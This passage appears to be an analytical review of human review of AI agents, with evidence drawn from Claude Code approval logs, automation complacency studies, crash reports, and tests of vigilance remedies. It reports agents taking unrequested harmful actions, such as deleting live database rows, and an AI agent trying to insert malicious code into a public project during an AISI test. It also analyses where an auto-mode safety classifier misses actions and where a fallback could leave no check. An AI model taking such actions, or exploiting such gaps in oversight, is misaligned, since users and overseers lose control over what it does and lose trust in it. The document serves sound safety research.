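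The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding what is wrong with code, and smallest on questions about reading code. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this practice probably made those participants better at debugging. If so, an assistant that prevents mistakes also removes some of the experience people need to recognise them.

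The participants had no knowledge of the Trio library to lose, so none of this is deskilling, even though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) likewise treats a professional learning an unfamiliar library as someone whose skill in it is still forming. The experiment can't show whether an expert in Trio would get worse after using AI for a year.

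The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. From the screen recordings, the researchers identified six patterns:

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
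| Left all the coding to AI | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, or better. The two highest scorers at first worked much like people who delegated fully, but then asked follow-up questions. Participants in the lowest-scoring pattern checked their code by having the assistant do it, which is a warning for reviewers.

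These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the groups were tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant. People who ask about concepts may be more curious or better at learning, and might have scored well however they used the assistant. Testing whether the questions themselves help would require assigning people at random to ask them.

The quiz also came only minutes after the task, so it did not measure how much participants remembered a month later. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, while many programmers now use agents that do the work with little prompting. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning even more, because people no longer have to think about what to ask, but they did not test one.

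Medicine has a similar gap in its evidence on learners. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that these doctors detected more adenomas while using AI. It recommends that future research prioritise studying how well they perform without AI after training with it.

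### From these skills to judging AI output

No study here measured how well people judge an AI system's work before and after a long period of relying on automated checks. The study of endoscopists came closest, but their unaided task was to search for growths. A reviewer at an approval gate starts with an action the agent has already proposed, often with a plausible reason for it, and has to work out what could be wrong. Either the habit of searching or the ability to judge a proposal could weaken without the other.

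The experiment with programmers gives some reason to worry about judgement, because the largest gap was in debugging, which is part of reviewing code. If people learn to recognise errors by making and fixing them, a new programmer who mainly reviews an agent's code may never become a good reviewer. The risk is less certain for experienced programmers, who already have this skill and may maintain some of it by reviewing.

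The colonoscopy results also suggest a way to tell a lost skill from a habit of relying on the tool. A company could test reviewers on seeded errors before they get an automated checker, on the first day without it, and again after several weeks of unaided work. If detection were low on the first day without the checker but recovered within a few dozen cases, the reviewers had probably been relying on it out of habit. A slow recovery, or one that required retraining, would suggest a lost skill.

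## Usage records, interviews and accident reports

Few organisations run such tests, so most evidence from ordinary work comes from coding agents' logs, interviews, video from cars and accident reports. The people in these sources had real files, deadlines or lives at stake. However, usually nobody knows how many errors there were to catch, so the records rarely give a detection rate.

### What approval logs can show

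Anthropic has published unusually detailed records from Claude Code, its coding agent, which used to pause by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The rise does not show that users became less careful, because the models behind the agent changed in those months, the mix of users probably did too, and Anthropic does not say whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

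Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

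Some users wrote very broad rules. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because the agent can write a program to do almost anything. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. The share of all users who had stopped requiring approval for most purposes is nearly half on the first reading and about a quarter on the second.

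A user who writes such a rule may be as alert as before but no longer sees most of the agent's actions. In the formula from the opening section, D(1 − sr), the rule lowers s, the share of dangerous actions that a person sees, but does not change r, the person's detection rate.

The 97% figure is harder to interpret because it doesn't show which actions users refused. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions. One user refuses all five, along with 25 harmless actions that she would rather handle differently. Another refuses 30 harmless actions and approves all five dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the detection rate is 100% for the first user and zero for the second. A reviewer who refused only the dangerous actions would approve 99.5% of prompts, more than real users do.

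Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. They may well do so, since its 1,053 testers blocked so few dangerous commands, but the approval rate adds little to that evidence.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented to them, so they don't approve everything. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The gap between 39% and 3% may therefore reflect how often people disagree with a plan as much as how closely they read it.

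Records of harm would be more useful than either rate. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% when an automated classifier checked the actions instead.

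Some harmful actions evidently went ahead in sessions that relied on manual approval. The comparison is weaker evidence that people review worse than the classifier, because users chose their mode and may have chosen differently for risky projects. A broad allow-rule could also have let some harmful actions through before anyone saw them, and Anthropic doesn't say how often that happened.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

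Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. A "turn" here is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
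| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, because a user who is asked to approve every action can refuse a prompt and so has little need to interrupt. If most prompts are for harmless actions, saving attention for the moments that need it could be an improvement.

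Other explanations could fit the records. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They are also heavy users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many new users never use the agent that much, and those who do may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

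People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The published list of common reasons has no separate entry for stopping a dangerous action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often, a more modest reading than Anthropic's.

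Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The staff probably intervened less because the agent needed less correction, so a lower intervention rate does not necessarily mean worse oversight.

An interruption also comes later than a refusal, after the agent has begun to act. A programmer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and undo the change, but stopping an agent doesn't help once a customer has read a confidential email it sent. Watching the agent is therefore a poor substitute for an approval gate when an action is irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents that other developers had built on its models.

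So the change in users' behaviour could be a sensible reallocation of attention for work that they can inspect and undo. To confirm this, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and measure the share of the agent's harmful steps that those users stopped before they did damage.

### How people describe their own checking

Interviews suggest that users do little active monitoring while an agent is working. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned the work with it, and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched it run. Most relied on rough signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long, and some said that an agent that had gone off course was easier to restart than to redirect.

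The developers worked hard on plans because they hoped to have less to fix later, which may help explain the high rejection rate in Anthropic's records. But many then took the two shortcuts from the opening section, trusting the agent's plan and trusting code that passed its tests.

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found reasons why reviewing an agent's code is difficult. One developer wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, and spent quite a while working out the code because the agent had written it. When developers asked for a fix, they felt they had to reread everything, since the agent might have changed other parts. Many coped by skimming. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched, although two agents can share a mistake, just as two reviewers can. Another had released a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month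 earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Others were much stricter. One developer read and approved every line of production code because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's account of how it worked. But another developer let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that nobody would depend on. It is reasonable to review production code more closely than prototypes, but a single approval rate for all of a company's work would hide this difference.

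Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which probably made live monitoring less necessary than it is for an agent that works for hours. The interviews also can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Even so, 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

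Before their experiment with silent defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals, about times they had accepted its output without carefully evaluating it. Some described becoming complacent in almost exactly the way the laboratory studies would predict. One examined the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent ran in the background.

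Some of these users knew they were checking less and had decided that the task didn't deserve more. Others realised only when something went wrong. One, for example, discovered that an AI system had cited an article that didn't exist. Safeguards that rely on reviewers to report when they are struggling may miss lapses that the reviewers themselves haven't noticed. One participant also felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". The interviews show how such lapses feel, but not how common they are, because the researchers asked specifically about careless moments.

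Many doctors also fear losing skill. In *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, Marchi and Corbetta (2026) surveyed 118 specialists who perform lung and airway procedures. Of these, 73% feared that routine use of AI would erode existing skills, and 83% feared that trainees would not develop them. Few had much experience with AI in this work, so the survey does not show whether their skills have changed.

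### Drivers over four weeks

Unlike the agent records, research on driving includes video of what people did instead of watching. For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Volvo cars to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks. The cars had Pilot Assist, which controls speed and keeps the car in its lane but requires the driver to watch the road. Using video from highway driving, analysts recorded how often drivers used a phone, ate, groomed themselves or did anything else that took their eyes and hands away from driving.

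The carmaker updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups:

| Share of time spent on distracting activities | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, driving manually | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| Group A, with Pilot Assist | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| Group B, driving manually | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Group B, with Pilot Assist | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Group C, driving manually | 15.2% | 18.7% |
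| Group C, with Pilot Assist | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the second fortnight they were more distracted with it. This looks like complacency developing over a couple of weeks. Drivers in group C were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning. They may have become complacent within days, or they may already have differed from the other groups. They did more highway driving, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits instead of its limits.

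The increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and group B for about 36 minutes. A quarter of that is nine minutes, so one or two people eating while driving could account for much of group B's result. The estimates are therefore very uncertain. In group B, the odds of being distracted with Pilot Assist were 4.4 times higher in the second fortnight than in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 15.8. Group A's interval included the possibility of no change.

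IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. This often-quoted finding came from an earlier analysis of group A's data, so it isn't independent support for the later study. Group B almost never took both hands off the wheel.

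IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a second month-long study, with a more direct lesson for designers of approval prompts. Fourteen people drove a Tesla whose Autopilot showed a reminder when it could not detect their hands on the steering wheel. If they didn't respond, louder and more urgent warnings followed. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%.

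The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before a reminder escalated, so they would have seemed increasingly attentive to anyone counting only the escalated warnings. But they spent more of the period around each reminder looking away or doing something else, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner. A reviewer who answers every approval request promptly could also be responding to the prompts while paying less attention.

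Neither study measured whether drivers missed hazards. The drivers may have chosen quiet stretches of road for eating and texting, which would make the added distraction less dangerous than it appears.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

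The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone, and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

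The NTSB ruled out operator fatigue as a factor. The operator had been on driving duty for about 45 minutes and had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency. The criticism that complacency is a circular explanation is weaker here than usual, because investigators could see on video where she was looking and did not have to infer inattention from the crash. The video can't show why she looked away, so the NTSB relied on earlier research to explain it, including the flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues. The crash fits what those experiments predict, but the NTSB's explanation isn't independent evidence for them because it relies on them.

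Uber had made the operator's attention more important while doing little to maintain it. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew in each test car from two people to one and gave that person both jobs. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference. Uber's replacement system would not brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, even to reduce the impact. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

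The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

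### Air France 447

The loss of Air France Flight 447 is a better example of missing skill. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections against pilot error. The captain had left the cockpit to rest. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and then lost lift. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

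The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found that the pilots noticed they had lost their airspeed readings but did not connect the loss with the procedure for it. They never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, although the stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Unlike the Uber operator, whose attention had wandered, the pilots were trying hard to understand what was happening but could not.

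Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had never acquired these skills, so the accident is not a case of deskilling, though people often cite it as one. Automation still contributed, because airliners normally cruise on autopilot and pilots get little chance to learn this kind of flying on the job.

The BEA also criticised the assumption that a surprised crew would control the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then apply the right procedure. Some of the analysts at Halden made a similar assumption when they underestimated how often crews would fail. The BEA found that the aviation industry's reporting systems had not revealed that crews repeatedly failed to apply the lost-airspeed procedure. Crews on earlier flights had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely, so there had been warnings that the procedure was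 a weak defence.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish discusses the Air France 447 crash and the Three Mile Island accident in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had limited control over what happened.

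The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They later charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she had a brake pedal and enough time to use it, and she had chosen to stream a television show. Blaming her seems fair but incomplete, because Uber could have replaced her with another lone, unsupervised operator in the same car and had good reason to expect the same thing to happen again.

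An organisation that puts a reviewer's name on every approval can easily find someone to blame after an accident, but the name does not ensure that the reviewer had the time, skill and information to refuse approval.

### Accidents and quiet successes

Accident reports also give a distorted picture of how people usually perform, because investigators study failures and have little reason to study the occasions when a reviewer quietly did the job. Here is an invented example in which reviewers face 10,000 dangerous requests and are inattentive for a fifth of them:

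| State of the reviewer | Dangerous requests | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 8,000 | 7,600 | 400 |
| Inattentive | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |

The reviewers were attentive for 80% of the requests and caught 80% of the dangerous ones. But someone who investigated all 2,000 misses would find an inattentive reviewer in 80% of them, and might conclude that reviewers hardly ever pay attention. Accident files are useful for learning how inattention leads to harm, but they can't be used to estimate how common inattention is or how often review works.

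Inattention that does no harm also tends to go unrecorded. Uber's managers found 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but they usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation. Nobody knows how many others they would have found by checking at random.

Successful human oversight occasionally becomes public. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer who had no part in the test rejected it. AISI acknowledges in its *Incident Report* that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. One rejection can't establish how often maintainers catch such code, because a successful insertion may have gone unnoticed. AISI is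 now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody spotted at the time.

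## Tests of measures that keep reviewers reliable or reduce the need for them

Tiredness, complacency and lost skill need different remedies. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on airport screeners and volunteers, and most sessions lasted an hour or less.

### Breaks and shorter shifts

A half-hour break fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers, and EU rules apply the same idea to airport security. Staff may screen X-ray images continuously for no more than 20 minutes before they take a ten-minute break or move to a different task. This limit seems to come from laboratory research on vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening, and later screening studies only partly support it.

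In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had airport screeners inspect simulated cabin bags for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not decline in either group, so there was no decline for the breaks to prevent. The screeners who took breaks reported less distress, which might matter over months of shifts. In a similar experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019), novices did equally well with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they chose. Everyone in that experiment could rest, so it can't show that rest is useless.

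Workload seems to matter more than time alone. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) studied airport records of how often screeners caught test images of weapons. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. At a slower pace, their detection rate stayed level.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, a four-month study at an international airport, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned screeners to sessions of up to 60 minutes or the usual 20. They analysed the 41 screeners who completed enough sessions. Among the 22 with longer sessions, detection held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time at high workloads, as screeners sped up. The researchers suggest considering a session limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

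However, these screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. The results for the later minutes therefore come mainly from people who still felt able to continue. Performance might have declined more among screeners who had no choice.

These studies suggest limiting how fast requests reach an approval gate as well as how long the reviewer works. A programmer running several agents at once may face a high workload within minutes, so a break after a certain number of requests could make more sense than one every hour. The studies provide little evidence on rotation, because the airport screeners in both groups either rested or changed tasks after each session.

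### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Even rested people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Airports address this with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener flags it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise rarely get because real threats are uncommon. In the United States, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

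In one comparison, detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how well the system works.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested probe trials in four experiments. In the first, students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. One version mixed in 50 extra displays, the probes, each containing a T and followed by feedback. With the probes, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant change in false alarms. Two later experiments, in which students looked for either a T or an O, gave similar gains. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in one and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the other.

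When every planted target was of one kind, such as a T, students found more of those but no more of the other letter. Eye tracking in a later experiment offered a possible explanation, as students tended to look first at letters that resembled the more frequently planted target but did not inspect more letters in total. A company that plants only deletion commands might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting deletions without helping them notice an agent about to email customer data to a stranger.

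Planting targets helped even without feedback, at least for the kind of target the researchers planted most often. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it detected more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%). This difference is weak support for feedback, because it was not significantly larger in the part of the experiment with feedback than in the part without it.

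These benefits also required many planted targets. In the first experiment, one display in six was planted, which raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. At that rate, a programmer who handles 100 real requests a day would also have to review 20 fake ones. A smaller number might still help, but the experiments don't show how much. Other researchers have tried making people wait before they can answer, but this did not remove the effect of rarity. That result is discouraging for designers who hope to make users more careful by disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds.

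Frequent planted items would make reviewers more suspicious during an occasional test, which would distort its results. Planting items continuously avoids much of this problem, because reviewers are then always working under test conditions.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Other remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, are meant to stop people from accepting an AI's answer without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three on 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing functions required participants to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to see it.

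| Participants who identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled how often participants answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works best.

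Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the forcing functions also led people to reject some correct advice. The averages imply that participants got about 67% of the remaining questions right with a forcing function and 72% without one. That tradeoff could be worthwhile at an approval gate, where allowing a dangerous action usually does more harm than refusing a harmless one.

Later trials have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. They were especially ineffective for participants who enjoyed effortful thinking less. In the heart-sound study, making their own judgement first did not protect doctors from a failing AI. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies, with 264 and 210 participants,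 in which giving people only part of an explanation reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. Full explanations worked better.

Making answers easier to check may be more promising. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. When an AI system asks to delete a folder, for example, the approval screen could list the files inside and when each was last opened. The reviewer could then notice live customer records without searching for them.

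### Keeping a skill in practice

Judging first might also preserve reviewers' skill, which these trials were too short to measure. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the software's marks keeps practising unaided, and the patient still benefits from the software. This takes longer than reading with the marks already showing, and it is still unknown whether the skill lasts over several years.

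Simulation is another way to practise, especially for errors that rarely happen at work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis by McGaghie and colleagues, which found that simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Most reviewers instead need to keep a skill they already have, and they may need to recognise a wider range of errors than a set of designed exercises contains.

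In the United States, licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in that role every calendar quarter to keep their active status. This is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of full-time work. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift duties under supervision before they can resume the role. Every year, licensed operators also take an operating test and practise responding to certain abnormal events, using a simulator where necessary.

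To fly a type of aircraft, US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the previous 90 days. This rule ensures some recent experience, but that experience alone would not teach a pilot to fly by hand at cruising altitude, the skill that the Air France 447 co-pilots lacked.

In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, encouraged them to have pilots fly manually more often, because constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Three years later, an audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who were trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flying. The audit also found that the FAA was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually.

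The regulator had therefore recommended a remedy without being able to tell whether pilots were using it. A company that encourages its programmers to write some code by hand will have the same problem unless it records how much they write and tests whether that is enough. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules for people who check AI output. These reviewers would have to do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take a regular unaided test, and work under supervision when returning after too little practice. Gan and Gan would set the minimum according to the detection rate the organisation needs, because a fixed number of hours can't guarantee any particular level of skill.

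### Asking less of the reviewer

A company can also make the safeguard depend less on the reviewer. Turan's simulation showed that escalating more actions can result in catching fewer dangerous ones, so it matters which actions reach a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for AI systems that build, defend and test software, and five criteria for choosing between them: how serious the consequences are, whether they are reversible, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to an attacker.

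Under criteria like these, an agent would not need approval to clean up its own temporary files, but it would need approval to send data to an unfamiliar website after reading an untrusted page. Urgency could sometimes justify acting before approval, such as to block an attack in progress. The framework is a reasoned way to divide the work, but Ghanem presents its central claims as hypotheses to test, and its effect on harm is still unknown.

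Reviewing a plan can replace dozens of separate approvals with one decision, provided people read the plan critically. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Participants found it more helpful to be asked how the result would change if the AI altered a step. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, or even worse.

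The participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. The experiment also used written drafts, whereas an agent can depart from its plan while carrying it out. Approving a plan protects against harmful actions only if the software also stops the agent when it tries something outside the plan.

Making actions reversible gives the reviewer more time. Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier replaces most approval prompts, lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because version control (software that keeps earlier copies) lets people inspect and undo the changes later. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having an agent finish a sensible unit of work and then show all its changes together. A reviewer could check them when rested, and would see how they fit together. But an earlier copy is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and restoring it can't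 retrieve data the agent has already sent to someone else.

When no qualified reviewer is available, it may be safest to delay irreversible actions until one is. Under Gan and Gan's reserve rule, waiting also reduces the spare skill an organisation needs. Claude Code has a basic version of this, ending the session if the classifier keeps blocking an agent that is running with no user to ask.

Stopping an agent can also be dangerous. If it halts halfway through moving a customer database, it could leave both the old and new versions unusable. Designers need to choose safe stopping points in advance, for instance by having the agent get every approval it needs before it moves the first record.

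### Replacing approval prompts with a classifier

In auto mode, Anthropic's two-stage classifier judges actions such as shell commands and changes outside the project. A quick filter blocks anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reconsiders the blocked actions, which reduces that share to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which human reviewers often rely on, so a persuasive but false explanation can't mislead it.

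In tests published in March, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. They don't include actions that went unnoticed, so the miss rate for those could be higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic accepts that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

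The classifier did far better than people in the experiment with 1,053 testers. In records from ordinary use, serious unrequested harm was also less common with the classifier (2.4% of flagged sessions) than under manual approval (6.3%). However, these sessions took place in May and June 2026, when auto mode was optional, so its users had chosen it rather than being assigned to it at random. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis.

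The focus on flagged sessions creates another difficulty, as these invented numbers show:

| | Manual approval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
| As a share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| As a share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Here the safety system flags three times as many sessions with the classifier as without it, perhaps because agents work for longer without interruption. The classifier then has the lower rate among flagged sessions but the higher rate among all sessions. If the safety system flagged fewer sessions with the classifier, the published figures would understate its advantage. Readers can't tell which case applies without the total numbers of sessions.

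A randomised trial would assign willing users to one of the two modes and measure harm in a random sample of all their sessions. Anthropic also had a chance to make a better comparison without a trial, because in August it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers but left it optional for large companies. Comparing how much harm changed in each group would reduce the effect of users choosing their own mode, although the groups differ in other ways.

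Together, the experiment and the records make it likely that the classifier is safer than the way most people approve prompts. They provide much less evidence about whether it is safer than a careful expert.

### When the classifier hands control back

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. One objection, based on Bainbridge's irony, is that the user has had less practice at reviewing because the classifier has been doing it, and must now judge the agent when it is behaving most unusually.

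A return to manual approval warns the user that something unusual has probably happened, whereas nothing marks out a dangerous prompt in a long series of harmless ones. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of three mistakes in a row is about 6 in 100 million, and twenty mistaken blocks would take around 5,000 actions on average. Real mistakes will cluster, because an agent may retry the same harmless action in slightly different ways, so false alarms must be more common than this, but a return to manual approval is still a strong sign of something unusual.

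Users may also lose little skill when harmless prompts are removed. Anthropic's testers had been approving prompts throughout their sessions and still blocked few of the dangerous commands. Approving one harmless prompt after another, without learning about any mistakes, is probably poor training for recognising a dangerous one.

A programmer who returns to the screen after two hours has lost track of the agent's work and has to figure out what it has done, why the classifier flagged an action, and whether the next command is safe. Clicking "approve" without checking any of this is the quickest way to get the agent moving again.

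Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules that let an agent run almost any command without asking, but restores them when the user changes to another mode. If Claude Code also restores them when it returns to manual approval, a user who has allowed all Python programs would have neither the classifier nor an approval prompt to stop a harmful one.

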